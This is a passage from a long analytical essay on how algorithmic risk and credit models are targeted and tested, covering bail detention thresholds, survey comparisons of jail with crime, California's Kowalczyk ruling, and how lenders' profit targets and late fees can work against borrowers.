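A regulator could test the profits on loans as well as approval rates. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (2025) proposes such an outcome-based measure for loan prices. It points out that a lender can misjudge one group's risk even with a neutral formula, and that an auditor who adjusts for every risk variable in the formula would find nothing wrong. But if loans to one group consistently earn more than loans to another, the lender may be charging the first group more than its risk justifies.

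### Measuring results when judges have jailed some of the defendants

A fair test of bail recommendations would compare defendants who would behave the same way if released. Nobody knows how the jailed ones would have behaved, which is the problem of selective labels again. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) shows how to estimate the comparison without knowing how any particular jailed defendant would have behaved.

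For each racial group, let *r* be the share of defendants whom the algorithm would release and *m* the share who would miss court or be rearrested if released. Let *j* be the share to whom both apply. The algorithm's release rates are then

$$\frac{j}{m} \;\text{ for those who would misbehave, and }\; \frac{r-j}{1-m} \;\text{ for those who would not.}$$

Researchers can calculate *r* by running the algorithm on every file. To find *m* and *j*, they would ideally use a judge who released everybody. No such judge exists, but some come close. New York assigns judges by a rota, which makes their cases comparable. Suppose 28% of released defendants misbehave under judges who release 70%, 30% under those who release 80%, and 32% under those who release 90%. Extending the line to a 100% release rate gives an estimate of 34% for *m*. The same method works for *j*.

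Arnold and colleagues applied this to 595,186 New York cases and 268 judges. They used boosted decision trees that had no access to race, and set the threshold to release 73% of defendants, as the judges had. The last two rows of the table follow from their estimates.

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss court or be rearrested (*m*) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would do so, and the algorithm would release them (*j*) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
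| Release rate among those who would misbehave | 65.3% | 48.9% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 85.4% | 82.9% |

Overall, the algorithm would release white defendants more often by 10.4 percentage points. The researchers averaged the gaps in the last two rows, weighted by how common each type of defendant was, and got 7.9 points, so about three-quarters of the overall gap was between people who would have behaved alike. A simpler formula based on most of the PSA's factors gave a similar result, with 6.7 points of its 9.1-point gap between such people.

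The method depends on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judges. This seems reasonable here, since fitting straight and curved lines gave estimates between 7.9 and 8.6 points. Ignoring the jailed defendants would have lowered the estimate by only 1.2 points, so selective labels biased it less than one might expect. The method also needs decision-makers who receive similar cases at random and differ in leniency. A lender that decides every application with one formula has no such decision-makers to compare, so regulators could seldom use this method on automated credit.

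### Which results should count

A regulator has to choose which results to test, and in the New York case the conclusion depends on that choice. Most of the 7.9-point gap comes from defendants who would have missed court or been rearrested. A regulator concerned only with needless jailing would look at the other defendants, among whom the gap is about 2.5 points and, at that release rate, too small to distinguish from chance. A regulator could also look only at defendants whom the algorithm would release. The estimates imply that 29% of white defendants and 31% of black defendants in that group would misbehave, so by that standard the algorithm is slightly lenient towards black defendants.

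Gillis accepts that people disagree about what counts as discrimination, so she doesn't specify an exact test. She argues that regulators can still learn something useful from the results. This is fair, but a results test only moves the argument over values from the people who write the objective to the people who write the test, who may at least be public officials.

Tests that compare groups can also miss harm that falls on everyone. If a lender raises its late fee from $25 to $40 for all customers, the gap between groups may not change. The same is true if a county lowers its threshold and jails more defendants of every race. A regulator could test for these harms by tracking total fees or days in jail, and the recession example shows that Blattner and colleagues' method isn't limited to racial gaps. But the regulator would then need a standard for how much is too much, because it couldn't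 judge one group's results against another's when the harm falls on everyone.

Testing results can also delay action. A regulator that waited for the defaults in the credit card study would have acted two years after the first loans. Blattner and colleagues add that regulators can't easily tell a bad model from bad luck by outcomes alone, so fines based on outcomes may make lenders too cautious. Gillis's test avoids the delay because regulators can run it before anyone applies for a loan, but it shows what the lender would charge, not whether borrowers could afford to pay. Blattner and colleagues would therefore combine checks before a model is used with penalties for bad results afterwards.

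### How declarations and results tests fit together

These tests would work better if lenders also had to declare their objectives. A regulator can't design a targeted explanation until it knows where its aims and the lender's differ, and a declaration that late fees make up a large share of earnings would help it find those differences. In a disparate impact case, a lender that had declared its target in advance also couldn't invent a business need to suit the model it already has. Testing results gives a regulator grounds to act against a lender that honestly declares a harmful aim. Cofone and Strandburg already combine the two approaches in their error profiles, using results to decide who has to explain an objective.

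The two views still differ over lenders that refuse the same people for different reasons. A regulator that looked only at approvals would have to treat them alike, while supporters of declarations would want borrowers to know whether a lender hoped they would pay late.

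## Can the aims of bail be measured and weighed?

Kleinberg and colleagues think a court can learn from a model with a precise target, while Wang and colleagues doubt that any available target fits the decision. Evidence can help with two parts of this dispute. One is whether records of missed hearings and arrests measure the flight and danger that matter under the law. The other is how bad jailing someone is compared with the crime it might prevent.

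### Missed hearings and flight

Courts and risk tools usually count any missed hearing as flight, though the word suggests a defendant who leaves the area to escape trial. In *Defining Flight Risk*, Gouldin (2018) divides people who miss hearings into three groups. Some flee the jurisdiction. Others, whom Gouldin calls local absconders, stay in the area but persistently avoid court. The rest miss hearings for reasons such as a lack of transport or childcare, and a court could prevent these absences more cheaply.

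Of every 1,000 people released on felony charges in 2009, about 830 attended every hearing and 170 missed at least one. About 130 of the 170 came back within a year, and about 30 were still missing when the year ended. The 30 only approximate the number who fled, because some may never have left town and some of the 130 may have fled and been caught. But fewer than one in five of those who missed a hearing stayed away for a year. *Unpacking Willful Flight*, from the Pretrial Justice Institute, a group that campaigns for bail reform, likewise describes deliberate flight as very rare.

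Suppose a tool estimates that a defendant has a 40% chance of missing a hearing. If the proportions are the same as in the 2009 figures, the defendant has about a 7% chance of still being missing a year later. A judge who would jail someone over a 40% chance of flight might release someone with a 7% chance.

The rate of missed hearings doesn't rise with the seriousness of the charge. In 2009, 5% of released murder defendants missed a hearing, and 28% of those charged with stealing a vehicle did. Judges presumably released only the murder defendants they trusted most, so the comparison is not a fair test of who would flee. But it does show that a model fitted to these records will mostly reflect people on lesser charges.

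Courts also record missed hearings differently. Gouldin cites a 2011 report which found that some courts log a failure to appear as soon as the defendant is absent. Others telephone the family, offer another date and count a failure only if the judge eventually issues a warrant. Two defendants who overslept could therefore have different records. Under the PSA, a recorded failure to appear in the past two years adds two points to a defendant's score for the risk of missing another hearing.

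A tool that predicts missed hearings may rank some defendants in the wrong order for flight risk. Leaving the area for good takes money and contacts, whereas many people miss hearings because they are poor. The PSA has no input for money, passports or relatives abroad, and when Gouldin wrote, no tool in use measured flight risk separately. Missed hearings and flight also call for different remedies. A text message or bus fare may be enough for someone who forgets dates or can't get to court, while a judge worried about flight can take away a passport or order GPS monitoring.

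Developers could respond by changing the target. Ludwig and Mullainathan would treat this problem as another case of bad construction, since recorded outcomes often don't reflect judges' goals. NAPSA, an association of pretrial services agencies, has proposed more accurate definitions of missed hearings and new arrests. Gouldin suspects that developers have kept the broad target partly because attendance records are cheap to obtain and a common event is easier to predict than a rare one.

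The second reason will remain after courts improve their records. Suppose ten of 1,000 released defendants will flee, and a good model flags eight of them along with 10% of the other 990. Of the 107 people flagged, about 7% will flee. With a better target, the judge would see estimates of the right risk, but they might show that hardly anyone poses a large one.

### Rearrest and danger

Rearrest also differs from danger. The PSA's broad target, any new arrest, counts shoplifting and stabbing a neighbour alike. Abebe and colleagues say the legally relevant risk at a bail hearing is that the defendant will abscond or violently harm someone before trial. Treating a broader forecast as a measure of that risk exaggerates the threat the defendant poses.

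The PSA's separate flag for violence is an improvement. In the New York bail study, using a model trained to predict murder, rape and robbery would have prevented far more of those crimes than using one trained to predict missed hearings.

Violent rearrests are uncommon even among the people a tool rates as most dangerous. Stevenson and Mayson's *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* cites a 2010 validation study of COMPAS in which 2.5% of defendants in the highest risk group were arrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one violent arrest.

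The true rate of violence could be higher, because victims don't report every assault and the police don't solve every reported one. It could also be lower, because some people arrested are innocent. Pretrial records can't show which error is larger. Any comparison between the harm of jail and the harm of crime should therefore use more than one value for the risk.

Judges can also confuse a defendant's dangerousness with the risk of flight. Gouldin (2016), in *Disentangling Flight Risk from Dangerousness*, warns that considering the two together may lead a judge to overestimate both. Considering them together also makes it harder to choose suitable conditions of release, since an order to stay away from a victim doesn't help get a defendant to court.

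### How likely an offence must be

Even with a perfect target, a court would have to decide how much risk justifies jail. Let *D* be the harm of detaining someone for a given period and *H* the harm of the offence that the person might otherwise commit during it. If *p* is the probability of that offence, detention prevents an expected harm of *pH* and always causes a harm of *D*. It does more good than harm only when

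$$pH > D, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{D}{H}$$

This formula is stricter than the general threshold formula for risk scores, which counted a harm only when the decision was a mistake. It counts *D* for everyone detained, including the people who would have offended. If a detention is half as bad as the offence, the general formula gives a threshold of one in three and this one gives one in two. The stricter formula is easier to defend for bail, because the law doesn't allow courts to punish people before trial. Stevenson and Mayson argue that a court must therefore count the harm to a detainee in full.

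The table applies three values of *D/H* to a month in jail and compares them with the 2.5% rate in the top COMPAS group.

| *D/H* | Lowest probability that justifies a month in jail | People jailed per offence prevented at that probability | Harm done for each unit of harm prevented, at a 2.5% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 | 20 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 40 |

The top group falls far short in every row. To justify jailing its members for a month, a court would have to consider a violent offence at least 40 times as bad as the month in jail. Counting violence that led to no arrest narrows the gap. But even if a violent offence is 10 times as bad as the month in jail (a ratio of 0.1), jailing the group would be justified only if there were three violent offences that led to no arrest for every one that did.

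Changing the length of detention doesn't help much. If the monthly risk stays at 2.5%, the risk over six months is about 14%, which sounds far more alarming. But the court would have to jail the person for all six months to remove that risk, so *D* rises about as fast as the risk. Officials who weigh a tool's six-month forecast against only the next few weeks in jail are comparing different periods.

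### How people compare jail with crime

Researchers can ask people to compare *D* and *H*, since neither can be looked up. Economists often estimate the harm of crime by asking people what they would pay to avoid it. Stevenson and Mayson instead asked people to compare the two harms directly, without using money. Respondents had to imagine both being in jail and being the victim of a crime. Stevenson and Mayson asked how much time in jail would be as bad as being burgled and, in another question, whether the respondent would choose a month in jail or a burglary.

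In the University of Virginia School of Law's podcast episode *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, host Risa Goluboff and Stevenson discuss how courts discount harm to the people they jail. Wording the question in the first person matters because respondents who imagine themselves in jail have less reason to discount that harm. This approach borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that rational people would choose fair principles if they didn't know their own place in society.

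The median respondent rated a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated (serious) assault. The third answer gives *D/H* a value of 1, the bottom row of the table, so a month in jail would be justified only if the person were certain to commit a crime at least that serious. For a month in jail and a lesser crime, the ratio is well above 1. If each further day in jail is as bad as the first, jailing ten people for three months does as much harm as 300 robberies, and a 20% chance of a burglary would justify less than five hours in jail.

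Stevenson and Mayson found similar answers among people who had been in jail, which suggests that the answers don't simply reflect ignorance of jail. Crime victims also gave similar answers, and there was little difference by race, gender or social class. Stevenson and Mayson also cite other studies that used this method, including one by the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, in which many respondents were surprisingly averse to confinement.

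Individuals can disagree even when the median answers of different groups are similar, and moderate differences between their answers greatly change the risk at which they would accept detention. Someone who thinks ten months in jail are as bad as an aggravated assault would accept detention for a month at a 10% risk of such an assault. Someone who thinks three months are as bad would require a 33% risk, and someone who thinks two weeks are as bad would never accept it. A county committee could include all three, and adopting the median answer would ignore how strongly the other two disagreed.

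Judges differ as well. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the most lenient fifth of New York City judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth. Some of that difference may come from how judges estimate risk, but some probably comes from the weight they give to liberty.

### Rare killings and discounted detainees

The survey result is most open to challenge on the worst crimes. An average violent offence may be much more harmful than a typical one, because a few end in death. Suppose, using invented figures, that 49 of every 50 violent offences are as bad as a month in jail, while the last is a killing that a respondent thinks as bad as 50 years. The average harm is then

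$$\frac{49}{50}\times 1 + \frac{1}{50}\times 600 \approx 13 \text{ months in jail}$$

The threshold for a month's detention falls from 100% to about 7.7%, which the top COMPAS group still doesn't reach. If one offence in ten were a killing, the threshold would fall to about 1.6%, and the top group would exceed it. A county could check which proportion is closer to the truth from its own records, but not from the survey's median answers for burglary, robbery and assault.

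A court could also argue that detention harms a guilty person less than it seems, because judges usually subtract time already served from a later sentence. Gouldin cites a study of people jailed before trial on misdemeanour charges in New York City. More than 20% were never convicted, and over half of those convicted received no jail sentence. So at most about 40% had a later jail term that a judge could shorten. If detention did those people no harm, a threshold of 100% would fall only to about 60%.

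Stevenson and Mayson leave out harm and expense to the public because they expect both crime and jail to cause them. Crime frightens neighbours, jail separates families, and both cost the state money. Leaving these effects out is a reasonable first step, but they may not cancel out for every offence.

Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts in practice give less weight to harm suffered by people accused of crimes, who are disproportionately poor, Black or brown. Under the formula, a judge who accepts the survey's median for an assault but jails someone with a 2.5% risk for a month is treating the defendant's suffering as one-fortieth as important as a victim's, which few judges would say in court. Stevenson and Mayson admit that giving defendants' suffering less weight can seem fair when there is good evidence that the defendant threatened a particular person, but they don't resolve how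 to reconcile that intuition with the presumption of innocence.

### What detention does later

Records can show some of what happens to people who are jailed, rather than how survey respondents imagine jail. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami whose cases had gone, largely by chance, to strict or lenient bail judges. Detention made defendants more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. It also made them less likely to hold a formal job in later years. It had no net effect on crime, because detained defendants committed fewer offences before trial but more afterwards.

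The result for crime matters most to the calculation. The probability *p* is supposed to measure what detention prevents, so the court needs to compare the number of offences a person would commit over several years if released with the number if detained. If *q* is the expected number of offences that detention prevents over that period, the test becomes *q* > *D/H*. When *q* is zero, detention fails the test however small *D* is.

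Jail may still prevent some crime. Studies of this kind measure effects on defendants about whom strict and lenient judges disagree. They provide little information about the few people nearly every judge would jail, for whom *q* may be well above zero. The results are most useful for the borderline cases that a bail threshold decides.

The effects on work and conviction are part of *D*, but it is unclear how to add them to the survey answers, because some respondents may already have been thinking of a lost job when they said a month in jail was as bad as an assault. Nam-Sonenstein (2024), in *Research roundup*, a review by a group that campaigns against mass incarceration, argues that detention starts to disrupt people's work on the first day. If so, releasing someone after three days prevents less of this harm than the number of days avoided would suggest.

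### The cost of a fairness rule

A court may also want its decisions to treat racial groups alike. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, write the problem as a sum to be maximised. Let *Y* be 1 if a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, let *d* be 1 if the rule detains that defendant, and let *c* be the cost of one detention measured in crimes prevented, which is *D/H* under another name. The value of a rule is

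$$E[Yd] - c\,E[d] = E[d\,(p-c)]$$

where *E* is an average over defendants. Each detention adds to the total when *p* is above *c* and subtracts from it otherwise. The best rule is therefore to detain everyone above a single threshold, whatever their race. The researchers prove that rules which also equalise detention rates, or equalise the rate of needless detention, generally need a different threshold for each group.

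Requiring a court to jail the same share of each group can lead to more violent offences, as an invented example shows. In one group of 100 defendants, 50 have a 30% risk of violence and 50 have a 10% risk. In another group of 100, 30 have a 30% risk and 70 have a 10% risk. If the court jails everyone with a risk above 20%, it jails 50 people from the first group and 30 from the second, and the people it releases commit 12 violent offences on average. If it must instead jail 40 from each group, it releases ten of the riskier people and jails ten safer ones in their place, which raises the average to 14.

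Corbett-Davies and colleagues used data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, to compare detaining an equal share of each racial group with applying a single risk threshold to everyone. They estimated that equal detention rates would have led to about 9% more violent crime, and that about 17% of the people in jail would have been low-risk defendants whom the single threshold would release. However, the single threshold produced large racial disparities in detention.

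The estimate depends on assumptions that are contested in the rest of the bail dispute. It gives every violent crime the same weight and every detention the same cost, and it leaves out long-term effects. The researchers say they could relax the first two assumptions without changing the mathematical results much, but that individual costs are hard to estimate. The Broward records also measure violence only through arrests.

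The size of *c* matters even more. If a detention is at least as harmful as the crime it might prevent, *c* is 1 or higher and the best rule jails nobody. Both groups then have a detention rate of zero, so requiring equal rates changes nothing. Safety and racial equality conflict only if *c* is low enough to justify jailing some people. A court should therefore decide how harmful detention is before it asks how much a fairness rule would reduce safety.

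Judges themselves may not use a single risk threshold. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a 2018 study by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang that looked at defendants whom judges had nearly jailed. If judges had applied the same threshold to both races, the Black and white defendants in this group would have been rearrested at similar rates after release. The Black defendants were rearrested at a lower rate, which suggests that judges set a lower risk threshold for jailing them.

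### A limit on detention in California

All these calculations assume that a court may jail anyone whose risk is high enough. The California Supreme Court rejected that assumption in April 2026. The case began when Gerald Kowalczyk tried to buy a hamburger with six credit cards, three of which belonged to people who had lost them. He had 64 earlier convictions, most of them for misdemeanours, and had previously broken the terms of his release. The trial judge set bail at $75,000, then refused it altogether. Kowalczyk stayed in jail until he pleaded no contest to one misdemeanour in exchange for a sentence of time already served.

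Chief Justice Guerrero (2026), in *In re Kowalczyk*, wrote for all seven justices that the trial judge had been wrong to refuse bail without first making the findings that the state constitution requires. Outside capital cases, a Californian judge may refuse bail in only two situations:

- The charge is a felony involving violence or sexual assault, and there is a substantial likelihood that release would result in great bodily harm to others.
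- The charge is any felony, the defendant has threatened someone with great bodily harm, and there is a substantial likelihood that the defendant would carry out the threat.

In both situations, the evidence of guilt must be strong, and the prosecution must prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard.

The district attorney relied on a 2008 amendment that makes public safety and the safety of the victim the "primary considerations" in bail decisions. Guerrero answered that the amendment sets judges' priorities within their powers and does not add to the list of people they may detain. So even if a score put the risk that someone like Kowalczyk will steal again at 90%, the judge could not refuse bail on that ground, whatever weight was given to theft.

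A court that counted only expected harm might detain different people. San Francisco's district attorney worried about people who sell fentanyl, a powerful opioid, while awaiting trial. Such a dealer might do more harm than someone charged with a minor violent felony, yet only the violent felony charge would permit detention, and only with proof of danger. In a concurring opinion, Justice Groban replied that judges can order searches, curfews, drug tests and monitoring. He accepted that some released defendants will flee or reoffend, and called this risk a consequence of a system that presumes innocence.

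The court also restricted the usual way around such a limit, which is to set bail higher than the defendant can pay. According to Mayson (2018), nearly everyone awaiting trial in American jails would go free if they posted bail. *Kowalczyk* requires Californian judges to consider other conditions first and, if they still need money bail, generally to set an amount the defendant can reasonably attain. The opinion leaves open one exception, for a wealthy defendant who faces a long sentence and poses a threat or a serious risk of flight.

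Within the permitted class, judges still have to weigh risks, since the constitution doesn't define "substantial likelihood" numerically. A 2.5% chance of violence would hardly qualify in ordinary English, so a high score alone should not be enough to detain someone. A low score wouldn't rule out detention either. The court had earlier upheld the detention of a man with no criminal record who was accused of helping a friend attempt a sexual assault. A tool that counted only past convictions would have given him a low score.

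Rules about categories create disputes over how to apply them. Sujung Kim, of the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, told Davis Vanguard, a local news site, that some judges had begun to classify offences as violent to avoid releasing people. One judge set bail at $100 for a homeless man with no money because he had recently begged, and an appeal court overturned the order. Kim's office represents defendants, so she is giving one side's account. Its interns recorded more than 85 hearings in one week, and figures of that kind could be used to test her claim.

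The limit can also change, even though it is a right. Californian voters widened the grounds for detention in 1982 and 1994, and Guerrero notes that they may do so again. Voters can compare results across thousands of cases before changing the limit, although no judge may override it to get a better result in one case.

### What would settle the dispute

Better records would resolve much of the argument about targets. Courts could note whether a defendant who missed court had left the area, avoided repeated attempts at contact or come back within days, and could separate arrests for violence from other arrests. If models fitted to these records showed that some groups had a 30% chance of committing serious violence within a month, a person who considers such an offence ten times as bad as a month in jail would have good reason to detain them. The same person would have good reason to release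 almost everyone if the highest rates stayed near 2.5%, and exactly how much worse they considered the offence would then matter less.

The weights need to reflect the full range of survey answers, including answers to questions about killings and about harm to families and neighbours. The calculation also requires estimates of how many offences detention prevents over several years, especially for the defendants whom most judges now jail. A threshold justified by the answers of nine respondents in ten would be far easier to defend than one based on the median answer.

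No survey can settle whether a court may give less weight to a defendant's suffering than to a victim's, or whether an unconvicted person should ever be detained for a month because of a forecast. Someone who rejects all such detention will object to a risk threshold of 60% as firmly as to one of 6%. Those who accept it in some cases still have to choose a threshold, and most bail laws leave that choice to the judge.

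## Do lenders' models work for or against borrowers?

A lender that counts only its own gains and losses may prefer loans that are bad for the borrower. Take an invented example with two loan applicants, A and B, either of whom would cost the lender $600 by defaulting. A has a 5% chance of default and otherwise pays the lender $100 in interest. B has a 20% chance of default and otherwise pays $300, made up of $100 in interest and $200 in late fees. In dollars, the lender's expected profits are

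$$\text{A: } 0.95 \times 100 - 0.05 \times 600 = 65 \qquad \text{B: } 0.80 \times 300 - 0.20 \times 600 = 120$$

A model trained to predict default ranks A first, while one trained to predict profit ranks B first, so if the lender has money for only one loan, the choice of target determines who gets it. Without the late fees, the lender would lose an average of $40 on B, so it wants B as a customer only because it expects B to pay late.

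Lender and borrower both want to avoid a default, but their interests conflict over late payment. The lender does best if the borrower keeps missing due dates and eventually pays everything. The loan may still be good for a borrower who needs the money badly enough to accept the late fees, but the lender's profit doesn't show whether the borrower is better off.

### Default, profit and other targets

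Ranking applicants by expected profit sometimes gives the same order as ranking them by risk of default. In Blattner and colleagues' model of a lender, each repaid loan earns a fixed return and each default costs a fixed amount. The most profitable applicants are therefore the ones most likely to repay, and the lender's profit motive affects only the cut-off for approval. The two rankings differ when some borrowers who repay bring in much more than others, as happens when some pay late fees.

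A lender can also predict lifetime value, the total profit it will earn from a customer. Suppose A and B each take the same loan repeatedly until they default. On average A takes 20 loans and B takes five, so A is worth $1,300 and B $600, ignoring the delay in receiving the money. This target gives the lender a reason to care whether its customers stay solvent, but also to keep them borrowing, because someone who clears the debt and leaves brings in nothing more.

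*Yielding Fairness* (Tavory, Bar and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta, studies a target for institutions that want to limit how much good business they turn away. The target is the value an account is expected to bring in, divided by the loss it is expected to cause.

| Target | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of default | 5% | 20% | A |
| Expected profit on one loan | $65 | $120 | B |
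| Expected profit until default | $1,300 | $600 | A |
| Expected value per dollar of expected loss | 3.2 | 2.0 | A |

Their training method makes this target easy to overlook. The developer fits an ordinary model to separate good accounts from bad ones, but weights each past account by the money involved. A borrower who paid $300 counts three times as much as one who paid $100. For people like B, the model's score is the expected loss as a share of all the money at stake, 120/(120 + 240), or 33%. If the developer left late fees out of the weights, the score would be 120/(120 + 80), or 60%. If the lender refuses anyone who scores above 50%, the point where value and loss are equal, including the fees changes B's refusal to an approval. An auditor who knew only that the model was trained to separate defaulters from payers would miss the effect of the fees.

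A fifth possible target is the customer's response to price. Suppose two people are equally likely to repay, and each has a 90% chance of accepting a loan that costs $100. At $150, the first would compare other lenders and have only a 30% chance of accepting, while the second would have an 85% chance. Ignoring defaults, the higher price cuts the lender's expected income from $90 to $45 for the first person and raises it from $90 to $127.50 for the second. Of these two prices, the lender earns most by charging the first person $100 and the second $150, even though they are equally likely to repay.

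Nobody outside the industry can say how many lenders use each of these targets, because lenders don't have to publish them. The scores that lenders buy usually predict seriously late payments, and a lender can then take profit into account when it sets its cut-offs and prices. Tavory and colleagues tested their method on public data, including credit and mortgage records, but this doesn't show whether any lender uses it. The offers lenders send and the money they make are better evidence of what they pursue.

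### Who receives which card offers

*Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?* (Ru and Schoar, 2020) uses more than 1.3 million credit card offers mailed to American households between 1999 and 2016. The researchers used software to record each offer's interest rates and fees, which page they appeared on, the size of the type and how difficult the wording was. They also had data on each household, so they could compare offers sent to people with different levels of education but similar incomes, credit scores, ages and family circumstances.

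They focused on back-loaded terms, meaning low charges at first and high ones later. More than 90% of offers mentioned late fees, over-limit fees and penalty interest rates only on the back pages, usually in small type. Low introductory rates were almost always on the front page in large type. Compared with people who hadn't finished high school, people with graduate degrees received offers with late fees 2% lower and over-limit fees 4% lower. They were also 11% less likely to get a low introductory rate, and their annual fees, which a customer can see from the start, were 11.7% higher. The pattern held among offers from the same bank.

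Two findings count against an innocent explanation for back-loaded terms, which is that less educated people may be short of cash more often and so may want a card that lets them pay later. First, an issuer whose customers wanted such terms would have advertised them clearly, yet letters to less educated people used simpler language on the front and harder language on the back. Second, richer people and people with high credit scores got more back-loaded terms than others with the same education, but they would have got fewer if the terms were meant for people short of cash. Less educated households also received more offers that were worse in every respect than another offer from the same bank at the same time.

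Default limits how far an issuer can take this strategy, because customers who don't understand the cost of their debt may be unable to repay it. To test whether issuers recognise this risk, Ru and Schoar looked at states that made unemployment insurance more generous, which makes people who lose their jobs less likely to default. Compared with other states, the share of offers with a low introductory rate rose by 18.9% and late fees rose by 2.7%. Issuers also moved more of the unattractive terms to the back pages, and made all these changes more strongly in letters to less educated people. A lender maximising profit from people like B, who pay late but seldom default, would behave this way.

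The differences in fees are small, however. A 2% difference on a $35 late fee is 70 cents. The cost to less educated borrowers depends on how often they pay the fees, which a study of offers can't measure. The researchers also didn't see the issuers' models, so they can't say whether a target, a marketing rule or an employee produced the pattern.

### The most profitable borrowers before 2010

Bank records fill part of this gap. *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, by Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, used monthly data on 160 million card accounts at eight of the largest American banks. The table gives the paper's figures for April 2008 to January 2010, grouped by the customer's FICO score when the account was opened. All are yearly percentages of the average balance.

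| | Below 620 | 620–659 | 660–719 | 720–759 | 760–799 | 800 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 20.6 | 19.2 | 15.2 | 11.8 | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| Fees | 23.3 | 10.9 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Debt written off, less recoveries | 30.8 | 23.4 | 15.8 | 9.7 | 6.3 | 4.7 |
| Profit after all income and costs | 7.9 | 1.3 | −1.6 | −0.2 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The customers with the lowest scores were the riskiest and the most profitable. Like B, they would rank last in a model that predicted default but first in one that predicted profit. If the banks had collected no fees from them and nothing else had changed, the banks would have made a large loss on them. This comparison is rough because some of the debt that banks wrote off was itself unpaid fees and interest (about 18% across all accounts). The profit on these customers is more striking because the period included a severe recession, when write-offs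 were unusually high.

Congress then limited the fees in the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act of 2009. An issuer could charge for going over a credit limit only if the customer had agreed to such fees beforehand. From August 2010, a late fee generally couldn't exceed $25, or $35 if the customer had also been late on one of the previous six payments. Critics predicted that banks would make up the money by raising interest rates or lending less. Supporters of the limits, including Mullainathan, also expected some of this.

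The Act covered consumer cards but not small business cards, which the same banks issued to individuals based on the same personal credit scores. Fees and interest on the two had moved together before the Act, so Agarwal and colleagues could attribute any later difference to the law. Fees fell by 5.3% of the average balance, or about $58 per account each year, for customers with scores below 660, and by 0.5%, or about $8, for everyone else. The researchers estimated the national saving at $11.9 billion a year.

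The study's best estimate is that banks recovered none of this through higher interest, though the data can't rule out a recovery of up to 61%. Credit limits and balances didn't change. The number of new accounts didn't seem to change either, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out a meaningful fall. The study follows the market for less than two years after the main limits took effect, so it can't show whether some banks later left the business or rebuilt their scoring models.

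Fees of this kind are still concentrated on certain products. In *Behavioral Cross-Selling*, Robinson, Russel and Shi (2025) used credit bureau data to study store credit cards. These cards held 17% of the balances in the sample but accounted for 45% of the missed minimum payments, each of which triggers a late fee. Store cards therefore had about four times as many missed payments per dollar of debt as other cards. They probably carry smaller balances, so the difference per card would be smaller. At several large retailers, direct revenue from card partnerships exceeded total operating income. Such a retailer has a strong motive to keep offering cards to forgetful customers, whatever its model predicts.

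### Prices that depend on a borrower's mistakes

A lender can charge more to people who are willing to pay more without exploiting them. In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) accept that algorithms which tailor prices to individuals can often make a market work better and might distribute goods more fairly. They see harm when buyers lack information or reason badly about what they are buying, because those buyers may choose something of little value to them or pay too much for something useful.

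Bar-Gill says in Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024) that adjusting prices to what people can afford and how much they value a product can bring in customers whom a single price would shut out. Charging one person more than another because that person has a stronger bias does consumers much more harm, according to Bar-Gill.

Two invented borrowers on B's terms show why this is hard to see in a lender's records. Both repay, and each pays $300. The first needed the loan to repair a car for work and would have paid up to $400 for it. She expected the late fees and comes out $100 ahead. The second would have paid up to $250. He expected to pay only $100 because he thought he would never be late, so he believed he would gain $150, but he loses $50. The lender's accounts show the same loan, payments and profit for both.

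A model trained on profit would rate both borrowers equally, even if nobody at the lender knew that the second was mistaken. If certain facts on file were correlated with overconfidence about paying on time, the model would learn to favour people with those facts because such people had been profitable before. A lender that did know this could call the target "customer value" and not say why those borrowers were valuable, which would be a form of masking.

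Any price makes the borrower poorer and the lender richer, so wanting higher prices can't be enough to make a lender's objective exploitative. A more useful test is whether the lender's gain depends on payments that the borrower would have refused to risk if they had known how likely those payments were. The second borrower's loan fails this test and the first borrower's passes.

A single price partly protects careless customers, because raising it also drives away careful ones. Personal prices remove that protection. In *Algorithmic Harm*, a reply to critics of their book, Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2026) again argue that unsophisticated consumers are especially vulnerable, but they also discuss the costs of banning personalisation and the practical difficulties of their own proposals. Their argument is about what pricing algorithms could do. Ru and Schoar's letters are evidence that card issuers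 treated groups of customers this way, but the letters stop in 2016 and don't cover prices that a model set for individuals.

### What a loan does to the borrower's next score

The harm from a loan may appear only after the borrower has defaulted and applies for credit again. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, built a simple model of this effect. Let *ρ* be the chance that an applicant repays. In their simulations, repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, so the expected change is

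$$75\rho - 150(1-\rho)$$

This is positive when *ρ* is above two-thirds. Suppose a default costs the bank four times as much as a repaid loan earns. The bank then makes money only on applicants whose *ρ* is above four-fifths, so each loan it wants to make also raises the borrower's score on average. Liu and colleagues prove that if the ratio of the loss from default to the gain from repayment is higher for the bank than for the borrower, a bank that pursues only profit won't lower a group's average score. They consider this condition realistic because a bank loses the whole loan in a default but gains only the interest from repayment.

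Late fees weaken that reassurance. On B's terms, a default costs the lender only twice what a repaid loan earns, so the lender breaks even at a two-thirds chance of repayment. At that same chance, a loan leaves the borrower's score unchanged on average. If the lender collected another $100 in late fees, its break-even point would fall to 60%, and it would profit from some loans that lowered the borrower's score on average.

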